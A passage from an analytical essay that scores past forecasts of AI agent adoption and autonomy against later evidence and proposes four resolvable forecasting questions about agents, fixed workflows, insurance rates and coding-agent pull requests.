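| 40% of business applications include task-specific agents (Gartner) | August 2025 | End of 2026 | The same test, at 40% | No published count |
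| 40% of enterprises demote or shut down agents over governance gaps (Gartner) | May 2026 | 2027 | 40% of companies name such a gap as the cause | 74% in one survey had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent, for any reason |
| Most agents are generally autonomous (61% of Deloitte's respondents) | Spring 2026 | 2030 | Over half of agents in use are at Gartner's Level 4 | 24% of large companies had any autonomous execution, by one strict count |
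| Agents are far from reliable outside narrow uses (Marcus) | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Agents miss a stated success rate in most kinds of work | True at a 99% standard, doubtful at 50% |
| The first agents may join the workforce and change companies' output (Altman) | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Companies' output changes measurably because of agents | Little sign of it outside coding |
| A major retailer reports over 5% of online sales through agents (State of AI Report) | 2025 | 2026 | The retailer's own report | Did not happen |

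Only the retail forecast came with a usable test. Gartner's forecast about decisions is the hardest to score, because nobody agrees on what counts as one decision. Suppose a company's employees make 50,000 decisions a day and its refund agent settles 2,000 cases, choosing five actions in each. The agent makes about 4% of the company's decisions if each settled refund counts as one, and about 17% if each action does. By the second count, the forecast would already have come true at that company.

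The word "agentic" causes similar trouble with applications. A vendor could add one model step to a fixed workflow, call the result an agent and have its product counted in Gartner's 33%. A feature that no customer has switched on might count too. Deloitte's phrase "generally autonomous" could describe an agent that needs a clerk to approve every payment, or one that people check only with a weekly glance at a dashboard.

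Whether Marcus's forecast was right depends on what "reliable" means, because the best agents of late 2025 could do tasks of several hours at a 50% success rate but perhaps only tasks of a few minutes at 99%. Altman forecast only that agents "may" join the workforce, so strictly speaking nothing could have proved him wrong.

Even a forecast with a clear number may have no matching measurement to check it against. Gartner forecast that coding agents would make 20% of public commits at the end of 2026. Lee (2026), in *가트너 2027 기술 트렌드 10개, 넷은 AI 에이전트 관리 기술*, compares this with an outside count from August, in which 19.4% of public pull requests carried agents' marks. Lee rightly declines to call the forecast a hit, because a commit is a single saved change and a pull request can contain dozens.

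### Did forecasters underestimate autonomy?

The cautious forecasts about agents might be too low if people have generally expected too little of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts against results. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

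Forecasts of AI capability were far too low, and revenue also grew faster than expected. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, a writer more bullish than most of the forecasting panel he joined, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, they had reached $100 billion by July.

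Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzed a survey by the website AI Digest. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were fairly close on a test of simple computer tasks, predicting 60% when the result was 72.6%, but were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. "Almost everyone" is therefore a little too strong for forecasts made only a year ahead.

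Forecasters modestly underestimated the only measure of adoption in Todd's comparison. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. This figure doesn't measure autonomy either, since a person who asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph is using AI on a work task. Todd also says that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Those effects are also poor measures of autonomy, because replacing a script with an agent doesn't eliminate anyone's job.

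Revenue can grow without companies delegating more cases to agents. If each agent-led run on Malik's platform used twice as many tokens, the platform's total token use would rise by about 89%, even though agents handled the same incidents. Revenue can also grow if companies spend more on assistants, or on coding agents that write fixed workflows.

Todd's own figures show revenue growing faster than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast AI development, even though overall progress has been slower. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

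Better models make it more likely that companies will give agents freedom, but companies also need permissions, tests and someone to bear the losses, and those take time to arrange. A Gartner survey found that only 22% of organizations had successfully scaled AI of any kind across several business units or put it first in their plans. Neither Todd nor Epoch AI compares an earlier forecast of how many cases agents would handle without approval with a later count, so neither shows that forecasters underestimated autonomy.

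### Four questions with a clear answer

**By December 31, 2028, will autonomous agents have replaced at least 25% of the fixed workflows that 200 large companies use for refunds and invoices in January 2027?** A replacement would count only if the company has retired the script and a model now chooses the next step. A yes would suggest that agents are more likely to dominate. UiPath said in March 2026 that it wasn't seeing agents replace robots in production, so the current rate of replacement is probably low.

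**Will fixed workflows have taken over, by December 31, 2028, at least 25% of the kinds of refund and invoice that the same companies give to agents in January 2027?** On Malik's platform, the share of runs handled by fixed workflows rose from zero to three quarters in eight months. A yes would point to a return to scripts if people wrote the new workflows, or to agents that build workflows if agents wrote them. If the answers to this question and the one about retired scripts are both no, the most likely outcome is that workflows and agents will each keep handling different types of task. To answer the question, someone would have to follow the same companies for two years and inspect their systems.

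**In December 2027, will at least half of the public pull requests on GitHub that change an automation script carry a coding agent's mark?** Researchers could count files in the folder where GitHub projects keep their automated steps, leaving out any file that calls a model. A yes would support the outcome in which agents build the workflows. The 19.4% that Lee cites for all public pull requests is a rough baseline. It omits agent-assisted work that people submit under their own names, and public projects may differ from a company's back office. Gartner (2026) expects that by 2029, companies will use 80% of new applications for less than a year, which would suit scripts that an agent can write in an afternoon.

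**By December 31, 2028, will at least three US insurers have filed liability rates that charge more for an agent than for a fixed workflow doing the same job?** Gartner predicts that insurers, not regulators, will drive AI governance by 2030, and many state filings are public. A yes would be evidence that commercial pressure favors fixed workflows, or hybrids that keep the risky steps in code. A no would be weaker evidence, because insurers can sell specialist policies without filing their rates, and an underwriter can charge more for broad permissions without considering whether the model or the code chooses the steps.
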